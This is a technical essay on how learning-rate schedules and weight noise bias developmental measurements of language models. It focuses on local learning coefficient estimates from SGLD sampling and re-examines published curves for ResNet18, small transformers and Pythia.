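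However, τ measures how far training has come and doesn't account for how noisy the current weights are. The theory assumes that training follows the average gradient smoothly, and the paper leaves gradient noise to future work. The omission is obvious for WSD. After an 80,000-step trunk, a 20,000-step linear cooldown increases τ by an eighth. The law predicts that this lowers the loss above the minimum by only about 4%, and it has no term for the extra drop as noise fades. In a cosine run, that drop is spread over most of training, so a curve can fit it without revealing the missing term.

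Plotting against τ is still worthwhile because it takes no extra work and corrects for the smaller updates. If a feature grows steadily with τ but seems to slow down when plotted against training steps, its development probably hasn't slowed. To separate progress from noise, the researcher needs the current learning rate as a second variable. Wang, Liu and Chen's model, which also uses the summed rate, includes a separate term for noise. But in a single cosine run, τ and the current learning rate change together, so separating their effects requires runs with different schedules.

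### Noise from one checkpoint to the next

Benchmark scores differ even between checkpoints with almost the same learning rate and amount of training. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy on the science test ARC Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of 1B models. In a developmental study that compares one early checkpoint with one late one, researchers can mistake a difference of that size for learning.

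The team was mainly interested in using small models to choose training data for large ones. Using models trained on 25 text collections, they measured how often two 60M models ranked a pair of collections in the same order as two 1B models did. They call this share decision accuracy. Averaging scores over each model's final checkpoints, instead of using only the last score, raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-test average. Most of the gain came from the small models, since averaging only their scores gave 70.7%. The effect on individual tests was usually under one point, and decision accuracy fell slightly on a few.

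When a run stopped early, a running average of the scores also predicted the final ranking better than a single checkpoint did at almost every stage. Heineman and colleagues got larger improvements by changing what they measured. When they replaced the share of correct answers with the probability a model gives to the correct answer, the signal-to-noise ratio on a set of math problems rose from about 2 to nearly 90. A continuous score like this is usually a better starting point for estimating when an ability appears.

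Grammar scores can be especially unstable. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial sequences, such as interleaved brackets, for 500 steps before ordinary text. Earlier researchers had credited this warm-up with teaching a general sense of grammar. The team scored each run every 1,000 steps and averaged the last six scores, from steps 5,000 to 10,000. They called a gain stable only if its average exceeded its standard deviation across those checkpoints. The warm-up with brackets raised the average score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, in 9 of 12 combinations of model size and training text, but only one of those gains was stable. On general benchmarks, the warm-up produced stable gains in 10 of the 12 combinations.

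Longer runs show that a single checkpoint can be misleading. For 3B models trained on the web collection C4, the warm-up appeared to raise the BLiMP score by 3.1 points at 42 billion tokens and lower it by 15.5 points at 100 billion. On another text mix, the difference went from −10.3 points at 42 billion tokens to +1.3 at 84 billion. In the same runs, the average gain on general benchmarks stayed between 0.7 and 1.6 points. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the benefit is real but probably comes from better retrieval of earlier text, and that there is no consistent evidence for a grammatical cause.

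Averaging scores reduces only the noise that differs between checkpoints. If every trunk checkpoint has a loss about 0.06 nats too high because its weights are still fluctuating, the average of 30 losses will also be about 0.06 nats too high. Merging the weights before evaluation can remove some of that shared excess. Averaging scores over a wide window also makes it harder to tell when a change happened. And because scores from neighbouring checkpoints are not fully independent, averaging six of them reduces the noise by less than the factor of 2.4 expected for independent scores.

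Any comparison across a series also assumes that the files contain different weights. According to an unconfirmed report, several revisions of Pythia-2.8B are identical. An analyst who didn't notice would see a perfect plateau where the model was still changing. Comparing the weights before the analysis would rule this out.

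## How noisy weights bias the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much of the weight space around a point has low loss. Researchers track it over training because changes in it often coincide with changes in what a model can do. Its definition assumes that the point is a local minimum, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Trunk checkpoints don't meet this condition, and the noise in their weights tends to make the estimate too low.

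### Counting low-loss weights

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC through a volume. Take a local minimum, a small ball around it and a tolerance ε. V(ε) is the volume of all the weight settings in the ball whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. As the tolerance shrinks, so does the volume, usually as a power of ε (sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor):

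V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC. With two weights and a loss of x² + y², the low-loss region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1 and halving the tolerance ε halves the area. With a loss of x²y⁴, λ is ¼ and halving the tolerance removes only about 16% of the area. A low LLC means many nearby weight settings work almost as well as the minimum.

Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds ½ to the LLC, however steep the rise. A direction in which the loss rises as the fourth power of distance adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, the LLC is d/2, which is why researchers read it as an effective number of parameters.

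### The estimator

Nobody can measure this volume directly for millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The sampler starts at the checkpoint and repeats this step, with step size δ:

new w = w − (δ/2) × [nβ × gradient + γ × (w − checkpoint)] + random noise of variance δ

The gradient moves the chain towards lower loss, the noise scatters it, and a pull of strength γ keeps it near the checkpoint. Here n is the number of training examples and β is an inverse temperature, but only their product matters. After a long run with small steps, the chain visits each setting w with a probability proportional to

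exp(−nβ × loss(w) − ½γ × squared distance from the checkpoint)

The estimate is then

LLC estimate = nβ × (average loss along the chain − loss at the checkpoint)

If few nearby settings have low loss, the noise raises the loss a lot and the estimate is high.

The theory recommends β = 1/log n, which makes nβ equal to n/log n. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses m/log m instead, where m is the number of examples in each sampling batch. In its language-model experiments m was 100, so nβ was about 22. Setting n to the full million lines of text set aside for the sampler would have given about 72,000. The paper uses the lower value because a high nβ requires tiny steps and very long chains.

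### Why the theory needs a local minimum

Around a local minimum, the volume of the low-loss region shrinks to zero as the tolerance does, and the LLC describes how quickly. If nearby points have lower loss, they are all within the tolerance, however small it is. The volume then approaches a fixed positive number, and there is no useful exponent to measure.

The estimator still returns a number in that case, but it can be negative. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the estimate must be positive at a local minimum, since the chain can only reach nearby points with higher loss.

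*Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) considers it unlikely that the language models in LLC studies are at local minima, and offers a partial explanation for why the estimates look sensible anyway. It separates the patterns in text into components, from common to rare, and defines an "effective" loss that leaves out the rare ones. If the model's gradients barely respond to those rare patterns, the sampler behaves almost identically on the effective loss and the real one. A checkpoint might then be near a minimum of the effective loss, because it has learned all the patterns that this loss includes.

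This helps with a model that still has rare patterns to learn, but it doesn't obviously help with training noise. Noise also displaces a trunk checkpoint in directions that matter for common patterns, and the effective loss slopes in those directions too. The theorem's conditions are also demanding. At the settings used for Pythia-6.9B, the curvature of the loss must stay below 30, but Chen and Murfet cite a much smaller image network with a top curvature of about 150.

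The main accuracy tests also don't show whether noisy weights bias the estimate. Lau and colleagues compared estimates with known values in deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, and found good agreement with up to 100 million parameters. The agreement held when they first trained the networks with SGD at a constant learning rate. But the training labels had no noise, so every example's gradient is zero at a perfect solution, and the weights can settle even at a constant rate. In text, the next token is always somewhat uncertain, so a language model's gradients stay noisy. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that SGLD agreed with a more exact sampler in a small network, but both samplers started from the true weights.

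### The bias for one displaced weight

A calculation with a single weight shows how displacement affects the estimate. It is an illustration, not a result from the LLC literature. Take the loss ½hx², which has its minimum at x = 0, and suppose that training noise has left the checkpoint at x = w. With a = nβh, the chain visits each x with a probability proportional to

exp(−½ax² − ½γ(x − w)²)

This is a normal distribution with variance 1/(a + γ) and mean wγ/(a + γ). The average of x² is the variance plus the square of the mean, so the average loss along the chain is

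½h × [1/(a + γ) + w²γ²/(a + γ)²]

Subtracting the checkpoint's own loss, ½hw², and multiplying by nβ gives

estimate = a/(2(a + γ)) − (aw²/2) × (1 − (γ/(a + γ))²)

The part before the minus sign is the wanted term. It is what the estimator would return at the minimum, and it is close to the correct value of ½ when a is much larger than γ. The rest is the displacement term, which always lowers the estimate unless w is zero. It equals nβ times the loss that the chain recovers by sliding from w to its average position. The chain can't recover more than the checkpoint's whole excess loss, so

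downward shift ≤ nβ × recoverable loss

For a quadratic loss with many weights, the contributions of the separate directions add up and the same limit applies to the total.

Suppose the recoverable loss is 0.05 nats, slightly less than cooldowns removed from the small models discussed earlier. With nβ = 30, the shift is at most 1.5, equal to the contribution of three quadratic directions. With nβ = n/log n and n equal to one million, the shift is at most about 3,600, equal to the contribution of about 7,200 directions.

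A shift of 1.5 is a small error in an LLC of 100 but a serious one in an LLC of 5. With a weak pull, the estimate falls to zero when nβ equals the LLC divided by the recoverable loss, which is 2,000 for an LLC of 100. Below that value, the sampler's noise is stronger than the training noise and the loss rises from its starting point, while above it the sampler's noise is weaker and the chain behaves like a small cooldown.

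The limit on the shift also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over tokens. Chen and Murfet write the training loss as a sum over all the tokens in a context. With 1,024 tokens, 0.05 nats per token becomes 51 nats per context, and at nβ = 30 the limit rises from 1.5 to about 1,500. Switching from an average to a sum has the same effect as multiplying nβ by 1,024, so an nβ value means little unless the researcher also reports which was used.

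### What published settings imply

According to the formula, four experiments would respond differently to the same displacement because their settings differ. The two-layer language model comes from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy*. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) studied a transformer that solves regression problems. Chen and Murfet list the settings for Pythia-6.9B. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) sampled single attention heads on strings of brackets. The last two columns are for a direction with a curvature of 1, chosen arbitrarily. Settling time, 2/(δ(a + γ)), is the number of steps in which the initial displacement from the chain's average position shrinks to about a third.

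| Model | nβ | γ | Largest shift for a recoverable loss of 0.05 | Wanted term after settling | Settling time and steps run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | 1.1 | 0.09 | 16 of 200 |
| Regression transformer | 30 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 1,300 of 4,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 65 or 650 of 100 |
| One attention head | 1.77 | 0.012 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 45,000 of 160 |

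(Pythia-6.9B has two settling times because Chen and Murfet give two step sizes.)

All four values of nβ are low enough to keep the shift small in absolute terms. But in two of the experiments, the pull is so strong that a direction with curvature 1 contributes far less than ½. The estimate then depends mostly on steeper directions and is well below the true LLC, even without displacement.

The attention-head chains have hardly any pull, but they are too short for such a direction to settle. A short chain acts much like a strong pull, keeping both the wanted term and the displacement term small. That study also averaged the loss over every update, including the burn-in. Lau and colleagues advise discarding the burn-in because the chain starts with a loss difference of zero, which lowers the average.

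### Tests for displacement

The next table uses one weight with h = 1 and a displacement that adds 0.05 nats.

| nβ | γ | Wanted term | Displacement term | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.375 | −0.141 | 0.234 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.455 | −0.496 | −0.041 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.484 | −1.498 | −1.015 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.495 | −5.000 | −4.504 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.115 | −0.612 | −0.497 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 0.015 | −0.086 | −0.072 |

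Raising nβ is the most informative test. The wanted term levels off at ½, while the displacement term keeps growing in proportion to nβ once a is well above γ. In a quadratic valley, an estimate that falls as nβ rises must therefore come from a displaced checkpoint. A rising estimate is harder to interpret because, in a real network, a higher nβ lets flatter directions that the pull had suppressed contribute to the estimate. Chen and Murfet expect rarer patterns to contribute too. This real increase can hide a growing displacement term.

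The common advice to use a large nβ makes sense at a minimum, but it increases the error at trunk checkpoints, which are displaced from the minimum. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that a larger nβ keeps the sampler closer to the minimum and reduces bias but makes the estimates noisier, while too small a value lets the chain cross into another basin. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy* recommends making β as large as possible, up to 1/log n.

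Researchers can also check whether the chain's loss falls below its starting value. If the average loss is below that value, the estimate is negative and something is clearly wrong. But the check misses moderate displacement. With an LLC of 100, nβ = 30 and a shift of 1.5, the average loss along the chain is still about 3.3 nats above the checkpoint's.

A stronger pull shrinks the displacement term, but it shrinks the wanted term as well. For one weight, the ratio of the displacement term to the wanted term is

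aw² × (1 + γ/(a + γ))

This ratio grows as the pull gets stronger, up to twice its original value. A stronger pull therefore cannot turn a negative estimate positive when there is only one direction, but it can when there are several, because it suppresses flat directions before steep ones. Suppose we add a second weight to the example, with a curvature of 100 and no displacement. At nβ = 30, the total estimate for the same checkpoint is −0.51 with γ = 1 but +0.30 with γ = 1,000.

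*Loss Landscape Degeneracy* reports stable estimates throughout training when the pull is strong enough. By this reasoning, that stability is not evidence that the checkpoints were near minima. The study also reused the same random noise and batch order at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve but does not remove any bias from displacement.

To measure the displacement term directly, one could run the sampler with the same pull but no injected noise, on large batches, until it stops moving. For a quadratic loss, it stops exactly at the chain's average position, and the displacement term is nβ times the drop in loss. Using the loss at this point as the reference, instead of the loss at the checkpoint, would remove the bias. In a real network, the run would also train the model slightly, so the correction would be approximate.

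### Negative estimates and sampler failures

Lau and colleagues say estimates can be negative because the chain doesn't start near a local minimum, or because it does but then moves into an area with lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a stronger pull toward the starting point (a larger γ), but warn that smaller steps and shorter chains may leave the area under-explored. Too strong a pull can outweigh the gradient, so that the samples no longer reflect the local geometry. They recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10 and reducing the step size while lengthening the chain.

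This advice helps when a chain drifts away or becomes unstable, but it does little for a displaced checkpoint, because the displacement term doesn't depend on the step size once the chain has settled. Smaller steps slow the chain's descent from the checkpoint, but the longer chain still has time to complete it.

In their experiments on the image classifier ResNet18, Lau and colleagues used one set of sampler settings for each group of training runs and removed negative or diverging cases by hand. They report that such cases were rare and removing them only widened the error bars. But this kind of filter catches only the most extreme bias. If displacement lowers an estimate from 100 to 60, for example, that estimate stays in the data.

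*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) reports negative estimates in a tiny network that represents six inputs in two dimensions. The network's known solutions differ in loss. When the sampling chain started from a high-loss solution, it sometimes moved to one with lower loss, which made the estimate negative. The researchers chose the step size separately for each group of solutions, over a hundredfold range, and discarded any chain with more than 5% of its samples below the starting loss. For one of the lowest-loss solutions, the estimate was 9.0, compared with a theoretical value of 8.5.

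The starting points in this case were true critical points, where the gradient is zero, so the cause was escape, not displacement. In a plot of the loss along the chain, an escape should appear as a sudden drop after a stable stretch, whereas a badly displaced checkpoint should make the loss fall from the first steps. Applying the 5% rule to a trunk series could also create a selection effect, because it would remove chains from the noisiest checkpoints most often.

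*Loss Landscape Degeneracy* proposes plotting the estimate itself as the chain runs. After τ steps,

running estimate = [(τ − 1) × previous estimate + nβ × (current loss − starting loss)]/τ

The plot shows three common failures. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. If the steps are too small, the estimate is still changing when the chain ends. If the pull is too weak, the chain escapes to a better solution and the estimate falls. The researchers warn that settings that work on the final checkpoint can fail on earlier ones, so anyone studying development needs to check the plots across the whole series.

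Some sampling failures are hard to see in any plot. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) tested five samplers on deep linear networks with known LLCs and up to about 100 million parameters. Plain SGLD was accurate on average only at step sizes where a significant fraction of its chains diverged. A version with RMSProp preconditioning, which rescales each weight's steps much as AdamW does, was accurate over a wider range. On a small language model, the preconditioned sampler returned no valid number when its step size was too large, while plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong one. The preconditioned sampler still overestimated the LLC at less degenerate solutions, which have fewer directions along which the weights can change freely. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses this kind of sampler for transformer language models.

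Every chain with a known answer in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark started at an exact optimum, so the results don't show how the samplers perform on checkpoints displaced from one. A better sampler may even make the problem more visible. Preconditioning lets the chain move faster in flat directions, so it could recover more of the checkpoint's excess loss in the same number of steps. A useful extension would be to start the chains at known distances from the optimum and measure how each sampler's error grows.

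### Estimating at a different point

The simplest way to reduce displacement is to start the chain from less displaced weights. In the quadratic example, averaging ten checkpoints with independent displacements cuts the excess loss to a tenth. A recoverable loss of 0.05 nats becomes 0.005, and the largest shift in the estimate at nβ = 30 falls from 1.5 to 0.15. Starting from the end of a cooldown branch also works. The cooldown leaves noise in the flattest directions, but this matters little here because even a moderate pull largely suppresses the displacement term in those directions.

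However, the result then describes the averaged or cooled weights, not those from which training continued. Cooling also tends to move the weights into a narrower part of the valley, which can raise the estimate. In theory, a quadratic direction contributes ½ to the LLC at any curvature, but the estimator only reaches that value when the pull is weak. With the Pythia-6.9B settings, a direction whose curvature rises from 10 to 30 during the cooldown contributes 0.125 before and 0.25 after, even with no displacement at either point. The estimate could therefore rise across a cooldown because the displacement has gone, the valley is steeper, or the model has learned something. Repeating both estimates with a weaker pull and longer chains would reduce the effect of curvature, and the run without injected noise would show how much of the rise came from displacement.

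Another option is to keep the trunk checkpoint and change the formula. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) uses the variance of the loss along the chain, so the calculation doesn't need the loss at the checkpoint. For a quadratic direction with no pull, (nβ)² times this variance is exactly ½. In the displaced example with nβ = 30 and γ = 1, the same formula gives 0.47, while the usual estimator gives −1.01.

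The variance method has its own difficulties. Differences between batches also make the measured loss vary, so the researcher has to subtract their contribution. The pull toward the checkpoint discourages the chain from leaving its neighbourhood but doesn't prevent it. If the chain moves down to the valley floor, the variance of its loss describes the geometry there, much as an estimate from a cooled model would, but the researcher doesn't have to do the extra training.

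## Published learning-coefficient curves and the learning rates behind them

Researchers have published local learning coefficient (LLC) curves for runs with a constant learning rate, for one in which the rate rose and then fell, and for Pythia's cosine schedule. Few of these checkpoints can have been at a local minimum of the loss. The resulting error in the LLC is at most nβ times the amount by which the sampler can lower the loss from the checkpoint, so we can identify which changes in each curve are too large to be explained by the weights not being at a minimum.

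Lau and colleagues published the curves for the image classifier ResNet18. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) published those for two small transformers in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, the first version of *Loss Landscape Degeneracy*. The Pythia curves come from *Compressibility Measures Complexity*.

| Model | Learning rate | nβ | Pull γ | Largest shift for a recoverable loss of 0.05 |
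|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | no schedule reported | 4,600 | 1 | 230 |
| Two-layer language model | constant | 21.7 | 100 or 200 | 1.1 |
| Regression transformer | rises, then falls | 67 or 148 | 67 | 3.3 or 7.4 |
| Pythia, 14M to 6.9B | cosine | 30 | 300 | 1.5 |

Some cells have two values because Hoogland and colleagues give conflicting settings. For the regression transformer, their list of sampler settings implies an nβ of 67, but their general rule of m/log m gives 148 for batches of 1,024.

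### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in an image classifier

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 to sort the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes. They varied the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.2, the batch size from 16 to 1,024 and the momentum from 0 to 0.9, one at a time, with five random seeds per setting. A higher learning rate, a smaller batch and higher momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and better accuracy on test images. They attribute this to the settings steering training towards simpler solutions.

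Weights displaced from the valley floor would produce the same pattern, because all three changes that lowered the LLC also push the weights further up the sides of the valley. A higher learning rate raises the excess loss, as do smaller batches, because their gradients are noisier. A momentum of 0.9 makes each gradient's total effect on the weights ten times as large.

The estimator is also very sensitive to displacement here. With β = 1/log n and 50,000 training images, nβ is about 4,600, so 0.01 nats of recoverable loss could lower the estimate by 46.

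A classifier's loss can't go below zero, so the sampler can't recover more than the checkpoint's own training loss. Lau and colleagues report that this loss reached zero in most runs, but the possible shift depends on the exact value. A loss of 0.001 allows a shift of up to 5, while a loss of 0.0001 allows only 0.5. Both losses would look like zero on an ordinary plot, so the published curves can't settle the question, although the logged numbers could.

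Displacement is also less likely late in these runs. Once the network classifies every training image correctly and with near certainty, each image's gradient is tiny, so little noise remains at any learning rate. The concern applies to checkpoints saved before the loss fell to near zero and to those from runs in which it never did.

In a second experiment, the same team trained a network with 1.9 million weights on handwritten digits, once with SGD and once with entropy-SGD, a variant designed to find wide regions of low loss. Both runs used the same learning rate, momentum and batch size. The LLC estimates were around 1,000, and lower for entropy-SGD than for SGD. With 60,000 images, nβ is about 5,450, so a shift of 100 would need 0.018 nats of recoverable loss, which is a lot for a network that misclassifies fewer than one training image in 10,000. So the estimator can probably detect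 real differences between solutions, although the two optimizers may also differ in how much noise they leave in the weights.

Another problem with the ResNet18 comparison is that the runs trained by different amounts. After 30,000 steps, the summed learning rate was 40 times as large in the fastest run as in the slowest. In the batch-size experiment, every run took 100,000 steps, so training used each image about 32 times with the smallest batch and about 2,000 times with the largest.

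This matters because a classifier keeps growing more confident after it gets every training image right, and the curvature of its loss shrinks as its confidence grows. The true LLC doesn't depend on curvature, but an estimate from a short sampling chain does. At these settings, a direction with a curvature of 1 reaches 93% of its final contribution by the time the team averages the loss, while one with a curvature of 0.1 reaches only 23%. A more confident network could therefore get a lower estimate without being simpler in any useful sense.

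Lau and colleagues also tried explicit regularization by adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss. A stronger penalty again went with a lower LLC. The learning rate, batch size and momentum stayed fixed, but this was not a clean control because the sampler used the original loss, without the penalty. Training with a penalty settles where the gradients of the original loss and the penalty cancel. That point is not a minimum of the original loss, and a stronger penalty moves it further from one. The sampler can then move from that point to lower loss, just as it can from a noisy checkpoint.

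The differences in test accuracy are good evidence that the runs found different solutions, but not that this caused the differences in LLC. We could test the cause directly by lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of each run and estimating the LLC again. If the ordering by original learning rate stays the same, with similar gaps, displacement isn't the main cause. The test would need little compute, because a run with all its LLC estimates averaged about an hour and a half on one GPU.

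### Five stages in a small language model

Hoogland and colleagues divided training into stages by fitting a smooth curve to the LLC estimates and placing a boundary wherever the curve levelled off. Their language model has two layers, about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. They trained it on about 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate of 0.001, so all its checkpoints are unannealed.

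The last column below is the change in LLC divided by nβ, with the sign reversed. This is how much the recoverable loss would have to change over the stage to explain the entire change in LLC.

| Stage | Last step | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change in recoverable loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | −1.22 |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | −1.04 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | +0.07 |
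| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | −0.40 |
| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | −0.08 |

Cooldowns lowered the loss of the small models discussed earlier by about 0.06 nats. If this model is similar, training noise can't account for the rises in LM1, LM2 and LM4, which would need changes in loss at least six times as large. Noise could be large enough to explain the changes in LM3 and LM5, but only if almost all of it appeared or vanished within a single stage. That seems unlikely because the learning rate was constant, though a partial change could still distort the numbers.

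Early checkpoints have another source of recoverable loss, because the model is still learning fast. Where the loss has a steady slope with a gradient of length g, the chain moves downhill until the pull stops it, and the estimate drops by

(nβ)² × g² / γ

With a pull of 100, that is about 4.7g². The gradient's length would have to shrink from 2.4 to zero to produce the whole rise in LM1. This could happen at the very start of training, so part of the rise may be an artefact of the estimator. Measuring the gradient on a few large batches would show how much of the rise is an artefact.

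The best support for the stages comes from measurements that don't use the LLC. During LM1 the model learned bigram statistics, and at the end its predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible score for a model that looks only at the current token. In LM2 it began to use token positions and improved on common sequences of three and four tokens.

In stages LM3 and LM4, the model formed an induction circuit, a pair of attention heads that continue a sequence seen earlier in the text. If "Dursley" has already appeared, for instance, the circuit helps the model complete the name when its first token reappears. The first-layer heads, which attend to the previous token, developed across both stages. The second-layer heads developed in LM4, when the model also became much better at using earlier text. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in LM5.

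The evidence is therefore weakest where the LLC changes are smallest. LM5 has no matching change in behaviour. LM3 has one, but that change continues without a break past the boundary at step 8,500. The team found LM1 to LM4 in all five random seeds, so the dip in LM3 is unlikely to be due to chance. But a systematic bias would also repeat across seeds, since they all used the same learning rate and sampler settings.

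A one-layer version of the model gives a further reason for caution. It learned bigrams, began to use positions and improved on common sequences at the same step as the two-layer model, around step 900. But its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, while the two-layer model's LLC rose.

The team also looked for stages using only the model's outputs. They recorded its scores on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, reduced them to the three directions that varied most, and looked for sharp turns or sudden tight curves in the resulting path. They found two, near steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of LM2 and LM4, but none at the boundary between LM3 and LM4. A bias in the LLC can't create these points, so they independently support the two boundaries they match.

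Hoogland and colleagues point to a later extension by Wang and others (2025), which measures the LLC of parts of a network, such as single attention heads. For a single head, the sampler moves only that head's weights, so it can recover only the loss those weights control. Each head in the two-layer model holds about 1% of the parameters. If noise adds about the same loss in every direction, as in the one-weight model, one head accounts for roughly 0.0006 of the 0.06 nats that noise adds in total, which shifts the head's LLC estimate by about 0.01 at nβ = 21.7. Comparing heads within a single checkpoint is probably also safer than comparing checkpoints over time, because the learning rate is the same for every head.

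### A regression transformer with a changing learning rate

The second transformer in Hoogland and colleagues' paper has about 52,000 parameters and solves small regression problems. It receives pairs (x, y), where y is a linear function of x plus noise, and must infer the function from earlier pairs to predict the next y. The learning rate rose to 0.003 at step 250,000, then fell until training ended at step 500,000. The loss is a squared error, so it isn't in nats.

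| Stage | Last step | Learning rate at the end | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Change in recoverable loss needed (nβ = 67 or 148) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 1,000 | near its starting value | −0.32 | +21.4 | −0.32 or −0.14 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | about a sixth of the peak | −2.21 | +149 | −2.2 or −1.0 |
| LR3 | 126,000 | half the peak | −0.07 | −12.3 | +0.18 or +0.08 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | 72% of the peak, falling | −0.05 | −44.1 | +0.66 or +0.30 |
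| LR5 | 500,000 | near zero | −0.029 | +3.56 | −0.05 or −0.02 |

At first sight, the last three stages look like displacement, because the LLC falls while the learning rate is mostly rising and recovers once the learning rate is falling. All five seeds went through the same five stages, but they also shared this schedule, so their agreement doesn't show whether the schedule caused the pattern.

Noise probably accounts for no more than a tenth of the 44.1 drop in the LLC. At the end of LR4, the loss was only 0.029 above its final value. The sampler is unlikely to find much lower loss nearby than the model reached after another 180,000 steps with a falling learning rate. If so, the estimate at that point was too low by at most 1.9 or 4.3, depending on nβ. Also, if noise had driven the LLC down, the curve should have turned up soon after the learning rate peaked at step 250,000, but it didn't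 turn up until about 70,000 steps after that.

The same reasoning is less conclusive for LR3. The loss at the end of LR3 was 0.079 above the final value, which allows a shift of up to 5.3 at nβ = 67 or 11.7 at nβ = 148, compared with a drop of 12.3. The shift would reach 11.7 only if the sampler recovered everything the model later learned, so most of the drop is probably real. The rise in LR5 is the most doubtful, because fading noise alone could account for about half of it at nβ = 67 and all of it at nβ = 148.

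Hoogland and colleagues found a plausible cause for the long decline. During LR3 and LR4, many of the scaling weights in the network's normalization layers shrank to almost zero, even without weight decay or any other explicit penalty. Weights that read from a channel scaled to zero barely affect the output, so the loss becomes flat in those directions. A drop of 44.1 in the learning coefficient corresponds to about 88 quadratic directions going flat. They don't claim to have proved the link, because the argument strictly requires the scaling weights to reach exactly zero.

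The maximum and total curvature began to fall around step 20,000, while the LLC was still rising, and began to rise again around step 120,000, while the LLC was still falling. The LLC estimates for this model therefore can't simply be measuring curvature, though estimates made with a stronger pull might be.

The model also got worse on unusually large inputs during LR3 and LR4, even as it improved on typical ones. Again, the team found no significant change in the final stage.

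### Pythia and tolerance to rounding

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* compares LLC estimates for Pythia with how coarsely the weights can be quantized, or rounded. The researchers restricted each weight to a fixed number of evenly spaced values and looked for the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5 nats. Over long stretches of training, this number increased almost linearly with the LLC (R² of at least 0.98), though the fits leave out some checkpoints.

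The researchers treat this as an independent check on LLC estimates for large models, where the true LLC is unknown. But both quantities mostly rise during training, and any two steadily rising quantities will correlate strongly. In the paper's plots, the critical number looks much the same plotted against training step as against the LLC.

*Dead-Direction Signatures* (Shirodkar and Narayanan, 2026) gives an example of a high correlation that proves little. On 14 small matrix problems with known answers, its LLC estimates had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the true values, but the product of two basic dimensions of each problem had a correlation of 0.99. On transformers trained to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), the LLC estimates didn't distinguish between four model widths, even with nine times as much sampling. The estimator may have failed, or the wider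 models may have been no more complex in the LLC's sense.

The theory behind the Pythia comparison also fails as a numerical prediction. For a small allowed rise in loss ε, it relates the bits needed per weight to the LLC, λ, and the number of weights, d:

bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

With ε = 0.5, this is λ/d. An LLC of 500 in the 6.9B model would mean less than a ten-millionth of a bit per weight. The researchers acknowledge that estimates in the hundreds are unrealistic for models with millions or billions of parameters. The data may still support a link between the two measurements, but not this formula.

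A simpler explanation is that both measurements depend on how much the loss rises when many weights change slightly. Rounding adds a small error to every weight. The sampler adds random noise, and with a pull of 300, each direction with a curvature well below 10 contributes roughly its curvature divided by 20. The estimate then behaves more like a measure of total curvature than an LLC, and higher curvature also makes rounding more harmful. This would explain the correlation whether or not the estimates are close to the true LLC.

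Displacement is probably a minor problem in these curves. Between the first checkpoint, at step 2,000, and the last, at step 90,000, Pythia's learning rate falls to about 38% of its peak. Suppose the recoverable loss is 0.06 nats at the peak and shrinks in proportion to the learning rate. The downward shift in the estimate then shrinks from 1.8 to 0.7, which adds about 1 to an estimate in the hundreds. This assumes that the sampler uses the average loss per token, as the paper's definition suggests. If it used the sum over a context of 2,048 tokens, the change could exceed 2,000.

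With a loss averaged per token, an estimate of 300 at nβ = 30 means that the sampled models are on average 10 nats per token above the checkpoint's own loss. Guessing evenly among Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so most of these samples would be worse than random guessing. Such an estimate describes weights far outside the valley around the checkpoint.

The researchers kept nβ and the pull the same at all of a model's checkpoints, hypothesizing that the choice of temperature then wouldn't distort comparisons over time. With fixed settings, a given recoverable loss always causes about the same error, but the recoverable loss itself changes as the learning rate falls. If two checkpoints both have a true LLC of 100, one at the peak learning rate and one at 38% of it, the loss figures above give estimates of about 98.2 and 99.3 at nβ = 30. At nβ = 1,000 the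 estimates would be 40 and 77, a large apparent rise even though the true LLC is the same.

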